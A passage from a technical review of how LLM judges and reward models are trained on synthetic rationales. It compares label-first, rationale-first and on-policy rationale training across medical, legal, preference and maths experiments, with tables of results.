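The most direct comparison of the two orders comes from medicine. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict from a person's health history whether they would be diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia within five years. Although these models predict risk rather than judge, their training has the same form as a judge's: an input, a label-conditioned rationale and a one-token verdict.

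The data covered 42,566 people, of whom 8,802 later developed dementia. The histories were sparse, with about 18 entries per person, such as epilepsy at 62 or a low score on a cognitive test at 70. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, was given each history and its outcome and generated an explanation of why the outcome was plausible, either in a free paragraph or in three fixed steps. The prompt restricted it to evidence in the record and prohibited printing the label. But the last step of the three-step version had to reach a conclusion consistent with the label, so the text still revealed the outcome.

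Su and colleagues tested every combination of three target formats, three training-set sizes, four learning rates, two base models and seven ways of generating the output, 504 configurations in all. Their main measure was ROC-AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen future patient a higher risk score than a randomly chosen control. A model that guesses at random scores 0.5.

| Training target | Mean ROC-AUC | Best configuration | Gain from ten times more data |
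|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.734 | 0.849 | 0.065 |
| Free rationale, then label | 0.604 | 0.698 | 0.030 |
| Three-step rationale, then label | 0.592 | 0.693 | 0.005 |

The 504 configurations are not fully independent, because they come from 72 fine-tuned models, each run seven ways on the same 853 people. But the gap is wide, and the best rationale-first configuration scored below the median label-only one, at 0.755. Using a base model with more training in reasoning did not help either. Qwen3-8B beat the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct when both learned from labels alone, but did worse when both learned from rationales.

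Bad rationales would be the obvious explanation. In one of Su and colleagues' two checks for them, a clinical expert rated a sample for logic, biomedical correctness, relevance to dementia and fidelity to the record. The average ratings ranged from 7.00 to 8.67, which the researchers consider high quality. This mostly rules out invented symptoms and medical errors. It doesn't show that the rationales distinguish people who will develop dementia from those who won't, since a sensible account of why one person with high blood pressure developed dementia would also fit many people who didn't.

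The second check added five worked examples, each with a rationale, to the prompts of models with no fine-tuning. Mean ROC-AUC rose to 0.648, from 0.563 when the models reasoned without examples and 0.552 when they gave only a probability. But no prompt used the same five cases without their rationales, so some of the gain may have come from the cases and their outcomes.

Then they changed the order. Using the same free-paragraph rationales, they trained models to give the label first and the explanation second.

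| ROC-AUC | Label only | Rationale-first | Label-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.782 | 0.738 | 0.814 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.771 | 0.676 | 0.788 |

Putting the label before the rationale recovered all of the lost performance. This is strong evidence that dilution was not the main problem. The label has the same tiny share of the averaged loss in either order, so dilution should have hurt label-first models too. Changing the order meant that the prediction no longer depended on text the model had written itself, and the leak hurts performance through that dependence.

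The harm was smaller in this experiment than in the main sweep. Qwen2.5 lost 0.044, compared with an average of about 0.10 in the sweep, and its rationale-first score of 0.738 was higher than any in the sweep. The direction of the effect therefore looks reliable, but its size evidently depends on the training settings.

Su and colleagues compared the best label-only model with the best free-rationale model, which gives its rationale first, on the same 853 people, 189 of whom developed dementia. The rationale-first model raised 86 false alarms, compared with 26 for the label-only model, and missed 112 cases, compared with 98. The label-only model's scores rose most for people with delirium, Parkinson's disease or cerebrovascular disease. The rationale-first model responded to some of these conditions too, but also to corneal disorders, retinal disorders and duodenal ulcers, which are signs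 of poor general health more than of approaching dementia.

For 119 people, the label-only model was right and the other model was wrong. In 77 of these cases, the other model flagged a healthy control on weak evidence, such as smoking or a high body mass index. In the remaining 42, it classified a future patient as healthy because the history contained no explicit dementia code. The researchers had cut off each patient's record a year before the first such diagnosis, so no history could contain one. The missing code therefore can't help tell patients from controls, even if it is an acceptable explanation of why a known control stayed healthy.

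Some of the ROC-AUC gap may come from scores that are too extreme rather than from worse decisions. A model that has just written a one-sided argument will probably give a risk near 0 or 1, which loses the fine gradations that help raise ROC-AUC. At a single cut-off, the average of the shares of patients and controls classified correctly was 0.72 for the label-only model and 0.64 for the other, a gap about half as large as the one in ROC-AUC. Extreme scores would matter more for a judge that has to rank many candidate answers than for one that only picks a winner.

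Su and colleagues also compared label-only and rationale-first training on cardiovascular disease, using Qwen3-8B and 1,533 training records. Label-only training scored higher (0.669 against 0.632), but at the fixed cut-off the label-only model identified 2.9% of cases, compared with 12.3% for the rationale-first model. This was a single run on people from the same source, so it only weakly supports a general rule.

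The loss has exactly the same form for judges, and the leak is the same, but the size of the harm probably differs. No chain of steps leads from a retinal disorder at 68 to a dementia diagnosis at 74, whereas a judge can settle the ocean pair from the introduction by counting animals. Writing reasons first can help judges more when they check facts or instructions than when they predict which of two poems people will like, a task closer to the dementia case. Mahan and colleagues found that label-conditioned rationales left a preference judge worse on unfamiliar data than no training at all, which at least shows that the harm can occur in judges.

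### What label-first order gives up

Label-first training removes the leak because the judge gives its verdict before writing any reasons. But the judge then loses the extra computation that made reasons attractive, so it can't recalculate a price, count the items in a list or step through a piece of code before deciding. Fine-tuning can make up for this on familiar data, but the judge still can't do a long calculation within a single token.

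The reasons also become less useful to a reader. A label-first judge learns $p(r \mid x, y)$, so it learns to justify whichever verdict it has just given. If it picks B on the ocean pair, its training has prepared it to write a good case for B. The explanation comes too late to correct the verdict, and its fluency is not evidence that the verdict is right.

A developer may accept this for speed, since the judge can stop after one token and write reasons only when asked. It is less clear whether training on rationales that follow the verdict improves the verdict. In the dementia experiment, label-first models beat label-only ones by 0.032 and 0.017. On a second measure that puts more weight on false alarms among the high scorers, Qwen2.5 gained 0.094 and Qwen3 lost 0.011. Those differences could easily be noise, so label-first training seems to give roughly the same verdict quality as label-only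 training, with an explanation added.

### Training the verdict on the judge's own reasons

The developer can keep the reasons first by training the scoring step on rationales that the judge wrote itself, so that its inputs are the same kind of text in training as in use. Text that the trained model would itself produce is called on-policy, and text from any other source is called off-policy.

Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, built an early version. Their reward model writes a critique of a response, and a layer like the one in a scalar reward model then reads the prompt, the response and the critique and outputs a number. Training has three steps:

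1. Fine-tune a Llama 3 model on critiques written by the much larger Llama 3.1 405B.
2. Have the fine-tuned model write its own critique of every response in the training data, and throw the larger model's critiques away.
3. Add the scoring layer and train on the preference labels with the new critiques.

The loss in the last step is the Bradley-Terry loss plus $\lambda$ times the next-token loss on the critiques, where the developer chooses the weight $\lambda$. The scores therefore have their own loss term, and its weight doesn't shrink as critiques get longer.

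On RewardBench, this model beat an ordinary scalar reward model by 4.65 points at 8 billion parameters and 5.84 points at 70 billion. When Ankner and colleagues skipped the second step and trained the scoring layer on the larger model's critiques, accuracy fell by 5.60 points at 8 billion and 3.03 at 70 billion. The drop at 8 billion is larger than the original gain, so a judge trained on the larger model's better-written critiques would have done worse than one trained without critiques. The larger model had also chosen the winning responses in the training data, so its critiques probably contained strong hints about those choices.

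*TRACT* (Chiang, Lee and Lukasik, 2025) applies the idea to judges that give scores from 1 to 5, and measures the mismatch directly. The training data was the Prometheus set from the previous section, in which GPT-4 wrote each rationale to fit a score it had been given. In the first stage, Chiang and colleagues fine-tuned a judge on these rationales and scores. They then had it score the training examples twice, once after reading GPT-4's rationale and once after writing its own.

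| Typical error in points, on the training examples | After the rationale used in training | After the judge's own rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1: trained on GPT-4's rationales | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| Stage 2: trained on the stage 1 judge's rationales | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The first judge was almost never wrong when given GPT-4's text, but its error was five times as large when given its own, even on examples it had trained on. A developer who watched only the training loss would have seen the lower figure, 0.12.

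In the second stage, the first judge writes a new rationale for each example without seeing the reference score. Chiang and colleagues replace the score it gives with the reference score and train a fresh copy of the original model on the result. Training error rises because the rationales no longer reveal the score, but error in actual use falls. The first judge's rationales trained a better judge than GPT-4's did, although GPT-4 rated them slightly lower, at an average of 4.50 out of 5 compared with 4.78 for its own.

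This breaks the rule that a training rationale has to agree with its label. Some of the new rationales argue for a 3 and end in a 4. With an ordinary loss that is a contradiction for the judge to copy, so TRACT uses a loss that treats scores as numbers:

$$\hat{s} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k \, p(k \mid x, r), \qquad L = \lambda\,(\hat{s} - s^*)^2 - \log p(r, s^* \mid x)$$

Here $s^*$ is the reference score and $\hat{s}$ is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. Suppose the reference score is 1. One judge puts 60% on a score of 1 and 40% on 2, and another puts 60% on 1 and 40% on 5. The ordinary loss is 0.51 for both. Their average scores are 1.4 and 2.6, so the squared error is 0.16 for the first and 2.56 for the second. A judge trained with the squared error can learn that its rationales tend to be a little harsh and adjust the score upwards.

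Chiang and colleagues tested each component on Mistral 7B. They measured the correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores on four test sets, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

| Rationales in training | Loss on the score | Score used in testing | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary | Most probable | 0.488 |
| GPT-4's | Ordinary | Most probable | 0.557 |
| None | Squared error | Weighted average | 0.623 |
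| GPT-4's | Squared error added | Weighted average | 0.556 |
| The judge's own | Ordinary | Most probable | 0.521 |
| The judge's own | Ordinary | Weighted average | 0.617 |
| The judge's own (TRACT) | Squared error added | Weighted average | 0.650 |

Adding the squared error did not improve a judge trained on GPT-4's rationales. The leak would explain this, since a better loss can't help much when the training text already reveals the score. On-policy rationales did worse than GPT-4's when the judge was trained with the ordinary loss and output its most probable score, so TRACT needed both the squared error and the on-policy rationales.

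Much of the improvement also comes from the numeric loss. A judge trained with this loss but without rationales reached 0.623, so the rationales added 0.027. They added a similar amount on Llama 3.1 8B. That is a small gain for a method that doubles the training time and requires the judge to write a paragraph before every score.

Chiang and colleagues found that the judge needs to be trained on both parts of the loss at the same time. When they trained it on rationales first and then on scores alone, its rationales deteriorated. Some ran on without stopping, and one contained "(Score 5)" in the middle and a 4 at the end.

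Training on unaided rationales with the reference label attached teaches the scoring step when to depart from the rationale. This improves accuracy, but it leaves some verdicts unsupported by the reasons given, which is a problem for anyone who reads them. Islam and colleagues trained their guardrail this way too. When two people checked 200 of its outputs, the final label agreed with the model's own reasoning in only about 85% of them.

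## How label-conditioned rationales affect judges on unfamiliar data

The main evidence on judges comes from a 2024 experiment by Mahan and colleagues, who trained several judges on the same preference pairs. The judge trained on label-conditioned rationales did well on familiar pairs, but did worse on RewardBench than the model it started from. Label-conditioned rationales also lowered accuracy in the maths and dementia experiments, though neither experiment involved training a judge.

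### The judges and the tests

All the judges started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and differed in how they learned:

- Two scalar reward models. One used the Bradley-Terry loss, and the other was PairRM, a newer variant for comparing pairs.
- A label-only judge, which answers with the letter A or B.
- A filtered judge. It wrote one rationale per pair without seeing the label, then trained on those that reached the right verdict.
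- A preference-optimised judge. Direct preference optimisation taught it to favour rationales with the right verdict over rationales with the wrong one.
- A label-conditioned judge. The writer's prompt named the winning response and asked for an explanation of why it was better than the other. The judge trained on the explanation followed by the verdict.

Mahan and colleagues trained one set of judges on UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000 pairs of general instruction-following responses, and another on UltraInteract, which covers maths, code and logic over several turns. For the judges that write rationales, they divided each dataset into three equal parts and trained in three rounds. In each round, the latest version of the judge wrote rationales for a part it had not yet seen and was then trained on them.

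Held-out pairs from the training dataset were the familiar data, and RewardBench was the unfamiliar data. Each score for a reasoning judge comes from a majority vote over 32 sampled judgements.

### Accurate on familiar pairs, worse than no training on RewardBench

| Judge, trained on UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, held-out pairs | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, reasoning first | 67.75% | 77.8% |
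| Label-only | 73–74% | 78.9% |
| Filtered | 67.4% | 77.1% |
| Preference-optimised | 73.9% | 81.9% |
| Label-conditioned | 73.2% | 69.5% |

On familiar pairs, the label-conditioned judge scored about the same as the label-only and preference-optimised judges, and almost six points higher than the filtered judge. On RewardBench, it scored eight points lower than the untrained model. Chance variation in a test of that size could explain only a point or two of that gap, though each score comes from a single training run.

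Mahan and colleagues give two RewardBench scores for the untrained judge, 75.18% and 77.8%. The higher one is probably the right baseline, because they also report 76.6% on the reasoning questions and 78.0% on the rest, which cannot average to 75.18%. The choice affects only the first-round comparison, where the label-conditioned judge's score of 75.8% falls between the two baselines. From the second round on, it scored below both.

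| Label-conditioned judge | UltraFeedback training: familiar pairs | UltraFeedback training: RewardBench | UltraInteract training: familiar pairs | UltraInteract training: RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 73.1% | 75.8% | 85.1% | 68.6% |
| Round 2 | 73.6% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 61.4% |
| Round 3 | 73.2% | 69.5% | 90.8% | 58.2% |

Each round of training on UltraInteract made the judge better on familiar pairs and worse on RewardBench, where its score fell to only eight points above guessing. A developer who checked only held-out UltraInteract pairs would have seen steady progress. The preference-optimised judge had nearly the same score on those pairs (90.2%) but still scored 79.2% on RewardBench.

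Voting can correct errors that vary from one sample to the next. It raised the preference-optimised judge's final RewardBench score from 74.4% to 79.2%, but the label-conditioned judge scored 58.2% with or without it. The label-conditioned judge therefore probably gave the same wrong verdicts in almost every sample, as it would if it picked a side in its opening words and then argued for it.

Other judges also generalised badly from UltraInteract. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, the label-only judge scored 70.8%, about six points below the untrained model, while the preference-optimised judge scored 87.2%. On the remaining questions, even the preference-optimised judge lost three points. So training on a narrow set of tasks explains part of the fall after UltraInteract. It explains much less of the fall after UltraFeedback, because the label-only judge was trained on the same pairs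 and scored slightly above the untrained model.

### When another model writes the first rationales

Mahan and colleagues also ran the filtered procedure on UltraFeedback while varying which model wrote the first-round rationales, using the judge itself, the larger Llama 3.1 70B, or GPT-4. None of these models saw the label, so the results are evidence about using another model's rationales, not about label conditioning.

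The three unlabelled rows for each writer in the paper's table are training rounds, since the 8B model's rows match the filtered judge's scores for each round in the appendix. The judge trains on the named writer's rationales only in round 1, and on its own filtered rationales in rounds 2 and 3.

| Writer in round 1 | Test | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the judge) | UltraFeedback | 68.63% | 67.68% | 67.38% |
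| | RewardBench | 77.34% | 77.61% | 77.05% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | UltraFeedback | 70.50% | 70.13% | 69.58% |
| | RewardBench | 77.09% | 68.78% | 63.43% |
| GPT-4 | UltraFeedback | 62.85% | 68.55% | 71.73% |
| | RewardBench | 69.58% | 75.63% | 78.29% |

Training on GPT-4's rationales made the judge worse than the untrained model on both tests. Two rounds of training on its own rationales then raised its scores to 71.73% and 78.29%. Another judge, trained on GPT-4's rationales throughout, scored 62.60% and 70.52%. This is the paper's best support for the idea that a judge should learn from text it might have written itself.

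The 70B results suggest the opposite. Rationales from the larger model did no harm in round 1, when the judge scored 77.09% on RewardBench. Its score fell to 63.43% over the two rounds in which it trained on its own rationales. Mahan and colleagues describe this as "somewhat worse generalization", which understates a loss of almost 14 points. Unless this run was unstable, on-policy rationales evidently do not guarantee that a judge will generalise to new data.

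### The off-policy explanation and its rivals

Mahan and colleagues hypothesise that the label-conditioned judge failed because its training rationales were off-policy. In their account, the judge could learn to imitate those rationales on familiar pairs, but on new tasks it wrote different ones and its verdicts got worse. They call for further study.

The paper doesn't name the writer of the label-conditioned rationales. Its general procedure takes each round's data from the latest judge, so the writer was probably the same model with the winner added to its prompt. In that case, it is less obvious why the text should be off-policy. Rearranging the probability identity from the previous section gives

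$$\frac{p(r \mid x, y)}{p(r \mid x)} = \frac{p(y \mid x, r)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

The left side is how many times likelier a rationale $r$ becomes when the model is given the label $y$. The right side can't exceed $1/p(y \mid x)$, because no probability exceeds 1. If the judge picks A on the ocean pair one time in four, giving it the label A can make a rationale at most four times as likely, which over 200 tokens is an average increase of 0.7% per token. If a model followed this rule, giving it the label would produce the same distribution of rationales as sampling many times without the label and keeping the rationales that lead to it.

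It doesn't hold for language models across different prompts. Asking a model to explain why A is better probably changes the text far more than knowledge of the label should. In the maths experiment, most of the harm came from asking the model to argue towards the answer, and Mahan and colleagues made the same kind of request in their prompt.

A leak of the label could also explain the scores on familiar pairs, but not those on RewardBench. A judge that picks a side in its opening words behaves much like a label-only judge, and on familiar pairs the label-conditioned and label-only judges both scored about 73%. On RewardBench, however, the label-only judge scored 78.9% and the label-conditioned judge 69.5%, so something else must account for the gap of about nine points.

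One possible explanation is that some rationales give invented reasons. The untrained judge disagreed with the label on about a third of the UltraFeedback pairs. When the same model was given the label and asked to write a rationale for those pairs, it had to argue for a response it would usually have rejected, and it may have made up a fault in the other one. A judge trained on made-up faults could learn to find them in other responses too. Mahan and colleagues did not have anyone check the rationales, so nobody knows how many contain made-up faults.

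The two sets of rationales also covered different pairs. UltraFeedback provides about 20,000 pairs per round, and a writer that is right two-thirds of the time leaves the filtered judge with about 13,000. The label-conditioned judge could learn from all 20,000, including those the filter drops because the writer judged them wrongly. That probably helps explain why it beat the filtered judge on familiar pairs. But the label-only judge also trained on those pairs and did not get worse on RewardBench, so the pairs alone can't explain the label-conditioned judge's fall there.

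The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's weights, may be a more mundane explanation. The paper lists a rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for the label-conditioned judge and $1 \times 10^{-6}$ for the filtered, preference-optimised and label-only judges. A rate 20 times higher could by itself make a judge fit the training data more closely and lose more of its earlier abilities. The lower rate could also explain why the filtered judge barely changed, although the label-only judge learned well at the same rate. Mahan and colleagues don't discuss this difference.

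The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the text, the pairs covered and the learning rate all changed at once. A fair test would use only pairs that the writer judges correctly unaided, collect one rationale written with the label and one without it for each pair, and train a judge on each set at the same learning rate. Repeating the test on the harder pairs would show how much further effect invented reasons have. The maths experiment came closer to this design, because one model wrote both sets of solutions. It found a large loss, so harm can occur even when the writer stays the same.

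### Distance from the learner's own text, and lost doubt

Work on mathematics and code supports part of the off-policy account. *Shape of Thought* (2025) fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on worked solutions. The models often improved more when trained on model-written solutions than on correct human-written ones, even when all the model-written solutions ended in wrong answers. Rewording the human solutions to resemble the style of the model being trained improved results, which suggests that some of the difference came from style alone. Many of the wrong solutions also contained useful correct steps, and adding errors in a controlled way steadily lowered performance. Performance therefore seems to depend on both how familiar the solutions are to the model being trained and how sound their reasoning is.

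This helps explain the judge results with different writers. Llama 3.1 70B belongs to the same family as the 8B judge and probably writes much as it does, whereas GPT-4 does not. But GPT-4's rationales hurt performance on both familiar and unfamiliar pairs, while label-conditioned rationales hurt it only on unfamiliar ones. Training on text unlike the judge's own writing would not obviously, by itself, hurt performance only on unfamiliar pairs.

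In self-distillation, the same model serves as teacher and learner, but only the teacher gets extra information, such as the solution. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that training a model towards shorter reasoning with fewer expressions of uncertainty can make it perform worse on out-of-distribution problems, even when the answers in the training text are correct. The size of the effect depended on how well the training covered the range of tasks.

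*On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (2026) tried the reverse. It trained Qwen3-4B, in a mode that normally skips extended reasoning, to write less like the same model does when shown a correct solution. The model began to reason at length. Seeing the solution apparently makes a model explore less, and training against this effect restores exploration.

Peng and colleagues make a similar argument about reasoning written by someone or something that can already see the answer. They expect models trained on it to pick up a style that is "linear, confident, and non-exploratory", and to do worst on unfamiliar problems, where they can't rely on patterns from training. In their experiments, a model trained to plan in abstract steps first scored up to 10 points higher than models trained on reasoning from writers told to hide the answer, and it kept more of its ability on out-of-distribution tests.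 Every writer saw the answer, so seeing it can't explain the gap. However, the better method also used a specially trained writer and a different format.

Judges could lose the same habit of revising an initial assessment. In the ocean example, the preference-optimised judge criticised A before changing course and choosing it. A writer told to explain why A is better has no reason to include the criticism or the reversal. A judge trained only on such one-sided text gets little practice at correcting a bad initial assessment. On familiar pairs, its initial assessments are usually good enough. Nobody seems to have tested this on preference judges, but it would explain why the harm appeared mainly on unfamiliar data and why voting did so little to reduce it.

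### How much seeing the label changes a rationale

*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared rationales written with and without the label. Its models judge whether an image would persuade people of a message such as "Make coffee at home". A model can judge an image persuasive when it merely shows a coffee machine, even if people find it unpersuasive.

Four larger models saw each image with its label and explained the label, then judged the same images without it. The researchers kept only the cases in which the verdict without the label was correct, so both rationales supported the same conclusion. They measured how similar the two rationales were with SBERT, which compares numerical representations of each text's meaning. Similarity averaged 91.6%, ranging from 89.7% to 94.5% across the four models. On ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording, the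 average was only 40.3%.

The high figure suggests that seeing the label changes the content little when the writer would have been right anyway, but two texts about the same image, message and verdict will look alike on almost any measure of meaning. For example, "A names two animals, as the user asked" and "A is shorter and more elegant" would probably score fairly high too, though only the first is a good reason. Lee, Kim and colleagues don't report how similar two label-free rationales from the same writer are, which would be a helpful comparison.

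The comparison also leaves out every case the writer got wrong without the label, where invented reasons are most likely. It is evidence that label conditioning doesn't corrupt every rationale, but it can't show whether the rationales for hard cases are sound.

A second check tested whether the evidence cited in the label-conditioned rationales affected the writers' confidence in their verdicts. For 100 images per writer, an image editor weakened the cited evidence. The writer's confidence fell in 74.5% of cases, compared with 53.5% after irrelevant edits. The cited evidence thus had some influence on confidence, although this check too used only images that the writers had judged correctly.

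Training on these rationales did no clear harm. Lee, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned four smaller models to write a rationale and then a verdict, and tested them on messages that were not in the training data. Compared with label-only training, average accuracy across the two classes ranged from 0.4 points lower to 3.6 points higher. The test images came from the same dataset as the training images, so the data changed much less than in the move from UltraFeedback to RewardBench.

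Two features of the data may have protected these models. Each learned from a larger model of its own family, and some prompts asked for evidence against the verdict as well as for it. Training still made the models' verdicts less sensitive to the cited evidence, even though the verdicts agreed with the rationales more often (99.1% of the time, up from 90.3%). Weakening that evidence lowered the models' confidence in 65.7% of cases, down from 75.1% before training.

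### Arguing backwards from a criminal sentence

If much of the harm comes from asking a model to defend an answer, a better request should reduce it. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JPO* on models that read the facts of a Chinese criminal case and predict the relevant articles of law, the charge and the sentence length. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct generated the training rationales with access to the court's actual judgment.

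In early experiments, the model writing the rationales tended to start from the judgment and then justify it. The researchers therefore required it to follow four steps in order: extract the key facts, find the articles that apply, determine the charge, and work out the sentence. To measure the effect, they generated a second set of rationales with an unconstrained prompt that let the answer come first, and trained another copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on those. Both prompts included the judgment, so only the instructions differed. Each copy went through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning.

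They scored predicted sentences with $e^{-3|\hat{S}-S|/S}$, where $\hat{S}$ is the predicted length and $S$ the real one. A perfect prediction scores 1, and one that is 20% too long or too short scores 0.55. They also had collaborators with legal training edit one decisive fact in each of 500 test cases, such as the quantity of drugs or the severity of an injury. They then checked whether the model's output changed in the direction the law requires.

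| Writer's instructions | Sentence score after fine-tuning | Sentence score after reinforcement learning | Correct response to edited facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first, unconstrained | 0.404 | 0.522 | 60% |
| Forward, in four steps | 0.422 | 0.551 | 83% |

The difference in sentence scores is small. If every error were the same relative size, scores of 0.522 and 0.551 would correspond to errors of about 22% and 20%, a difference of roughly a week on a one-year sentence. The difference on edited facts is far larger. After both stages of training, the model with answer-first rationales responded correctly in 60% of cases, about the same as the forward model's 61% before reinforcement learning.

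An ordinary test can miss this problem because most cases resemble earlier ones, so a model can predict the typical sentence without using the decisive fact. Suppose a model has learned to justify the usual sentence for fights between neighbours that end in a minor injury. It will score well until someone edits a case to make the injury serious. The edited cases are effectively a small sample of unfamiliar data, though they come from the same source as the training cases.

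The forward prompt reversed the order and also imposed four fixed steps. Reinforcement learning then rewarded complete and mutually consistent steps, which may have favoured the model that had already learned the format. The result therefore supports changing the instructions but does not show which part of the change mattered. It does show that two sets of label-conditioned rationales can have very different effects.

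Kang and colleagues also tested their models on two outside collections of Chinese criminal cases. On one of them, LawBench, the 7B model's sentence score rose from 0.182 before training to 0.377 after fine-tuning on forward rationales alone. Label-conditioned training therefore made this model much better on data from another source, but the task was the same and the untrained model was poor at it. Llama 3.1 8B was already right on more than three-quarters of RewardBench, so its score had much further to fall.

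### Label-conditioned rationales in later judges

No later study appears to have repeated Mahan and colleagues' comparison on preference judges while keeping the preference pairs, rationale writer and learning rate the same. However, some later judges trained on label-conditioned rationales still perform well on unfamiliar benchmarks. GRAM-R², which trained mostly on such rationales, scored well on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. This may be because the model that wrote its rationales had learned from human reasons, rather than just being asked to defend the winner.

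In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-GRM-27B on both filtered and label-conditioned rationales. This judge writes its own criteria and a critique before it scores each response. They sampled several unaided critiques per item and discarded those with the wrong verdict. They also dropped items on which every attempt was right, because these were too easy to teach the judge much. Because the model writing the critiques almost never got some items right, they added one attempt per item with the best response named in the prompt, and kept it if the resulting scores ranked that response first.

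Liu, Wang and colleagues noticed that critiques written with this hint sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks, where a judge most needs to work through the steps. The largest fall on RewardBench that Mahan and colleagues reported also followed training on reasoning data. Liu, Wang and colleagues saw the shortcuts as a reason to add reinforcement learning after fine-tuning. There, the judge writes its critiques without a hint and earns a reward of 1 if it scores the best response highest and −1 otherwise.

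## Judges trained on rationales compared with judges trained on labels alone

A developer who doubts the quality of synthetic rationales can train on labels alone. In Mahan and colleagues' experiment, the label-only judge did better on unfamiliar data than the label-conditioned judge but worse than the preference-optimised one. Label-only training also worked better than rationale-first training for predicting dementia. Other studies suggest that the better choice depends heavily on the task, though few of them vary only the training target.

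### Maths and other checkable tasks

The strongest early results for rationales come from *Generative Verifiers*. Zhang and colleagues compared how well three models picked the best of many candidate solutions: a judge that answers "Yes" or "No" immediately, a judge that first writes a step-by-step check, and a scalar model.

The immediate judge did about as well as the scalar model or slightly better, so answering with a word instead of a number helped little. Writing out a check before answering helped much more, especially on problems harder than those in training. In one test, the judges were trained to check word puzzles, such as sorting lists of two to four words, and then tested on lists of five or six. The judge that wrote out its checks chose answers almost as well as a perfect judge would have. Its training rationales contained no mistakes because a program generated them, which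 is rarely possible outside such puzzles.

For maths, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the rationales. To reduce lucky guesses, Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini a correct reference solution, then kept the rationales that reached the right verdict. A reference solution more or less reveals the label, but it also shows the steps needed to find the error. Rationales written with a reference solution trained a better judge than those written without one. The finished judge works without a reference solution.

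The table shows the share of maths questions solved in each of four sets when a judge picked from 32 candidate answers. The judges had trained only on grade-school problems.

| Questions | No judge | Scalar model | Judge trained on rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High school | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

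The paper's headline gain on abstract algebra, from 37.9% to 53.5%, is measured against using no judge. A scalar model provides 12.1 of those 15.6 points, and the rationales add the other 3.5. The advantage over the scalar model grows with difficulty, from 0.5 points to 3.5, as expected if rationales help by letting the judge work through the problem.

Some of that advantage comes from averaging 32 rationales per candidate, although on college maths a single rationale could already beat the scalar model. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) points out that a scalar model needs only one pass per candidate, so a developer could use the saved computation to generate more candidates. Comparisons that fix the number of candidates therefore favour the judge that writes rationales.

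ThinkPRM (2025), a later judge of this kind, writes out a check of each step in a solution. According to the survey *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025), ThinkPRM outperformed models trained on over 100 times more human-labelled data. Rationales may therefore be able to replace many labels when each step can be checked, but the comparison did not test rationales against labels as training targets on the same data.

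### Sentiment, inference and other classification tasks

Results for rationales are much less favourable in ordinary classification. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 7B on 18 tasks with and without rationales, using the same settings for both. GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales without seeing the label, and had up to ten tries per question to reach the right answer.

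Rationales raised accuracy by more than 40 points on each of the four maths datasets and also helped on two sets of school science questions. Accuracy fell on 11 of the other 12 tasks, which included judging sentiment, spotting paraphrases and deciding which sense of a word a sentence uses.

The effect had the same direction in smaller tests with other base models and with stronger models writing the rationales. It also had the same direction on three datasets when the researchers searched learning rates from $5 \times 10^{-7}$ to $5 \times 10^{-4}$. A badly chosen learning rate is therefore unlikely to explain this result, though it could explain some of the harm in Mahan and colleagues' experiment.

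Lucky guesses might explain part of the result, since almost any question with two possible answers will pass the filter within ten tries. Zhu and colleagues briefly checked the rationales and were satisfied with their quality, but such a check can easily miss a fluent argument for a guessed answer.

The study also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Rationales improved calibration on 12 of the 18 tasks. On the five tasks that improved most, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.506 to 0.059.

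Some of the improvement in calibration may simply reflect higher accuracy. Zhu and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and used the share that agreed as the model's confidence. A label-only model that gives the same answer all ten times has 100% confidence, so if it is right on half the questions, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 0.5. Raising its accuracy would shrink that gap even if the model were no better at recognising when it was wrong. This probably explains much of the 0.97 correlation between the gains in accuracy and calibration.

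It is harder to establish whether rationales help a classifier on unfamiliar data. In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) studied self-rationalisation, in which a model gives both a label and an explanation. They trained 704 models to give the label first and tested them on 19 out-of-distribution datasets covering logical inference between sentences, fact-checking and detecting invented claims in summaries.

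The choice of training dataset mattered more than the method for selecting examples from it. Fact-checking data with GPT-3's explanations gave better average results than sentence pairs with human explanations, so models trained on synthetic explanations can transfer well. But the two datasets also have different tasks, and all 704 models learned to write explanations, so the main comparison can't show whether the explanations helped.

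### Safety classifiers

Guardrail studies come closest to the comparison a judge developer would want, because several of them used the same training set. That training set comes from GuardReasoner, a 2025 guardrail that reasons before it answers. It contains about 127,000 conversations, with rationales and labels for whether the request is harmful, whether the response refuses it, and whether the response is harmful.

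*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) trained the same base models on this data with and without the rationales. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison but started from GuardReasoner's models, which had already learned from rationales, so its label-only guardrails may have kept some of the benefit. The scores below are F1 averaged over the three questions.

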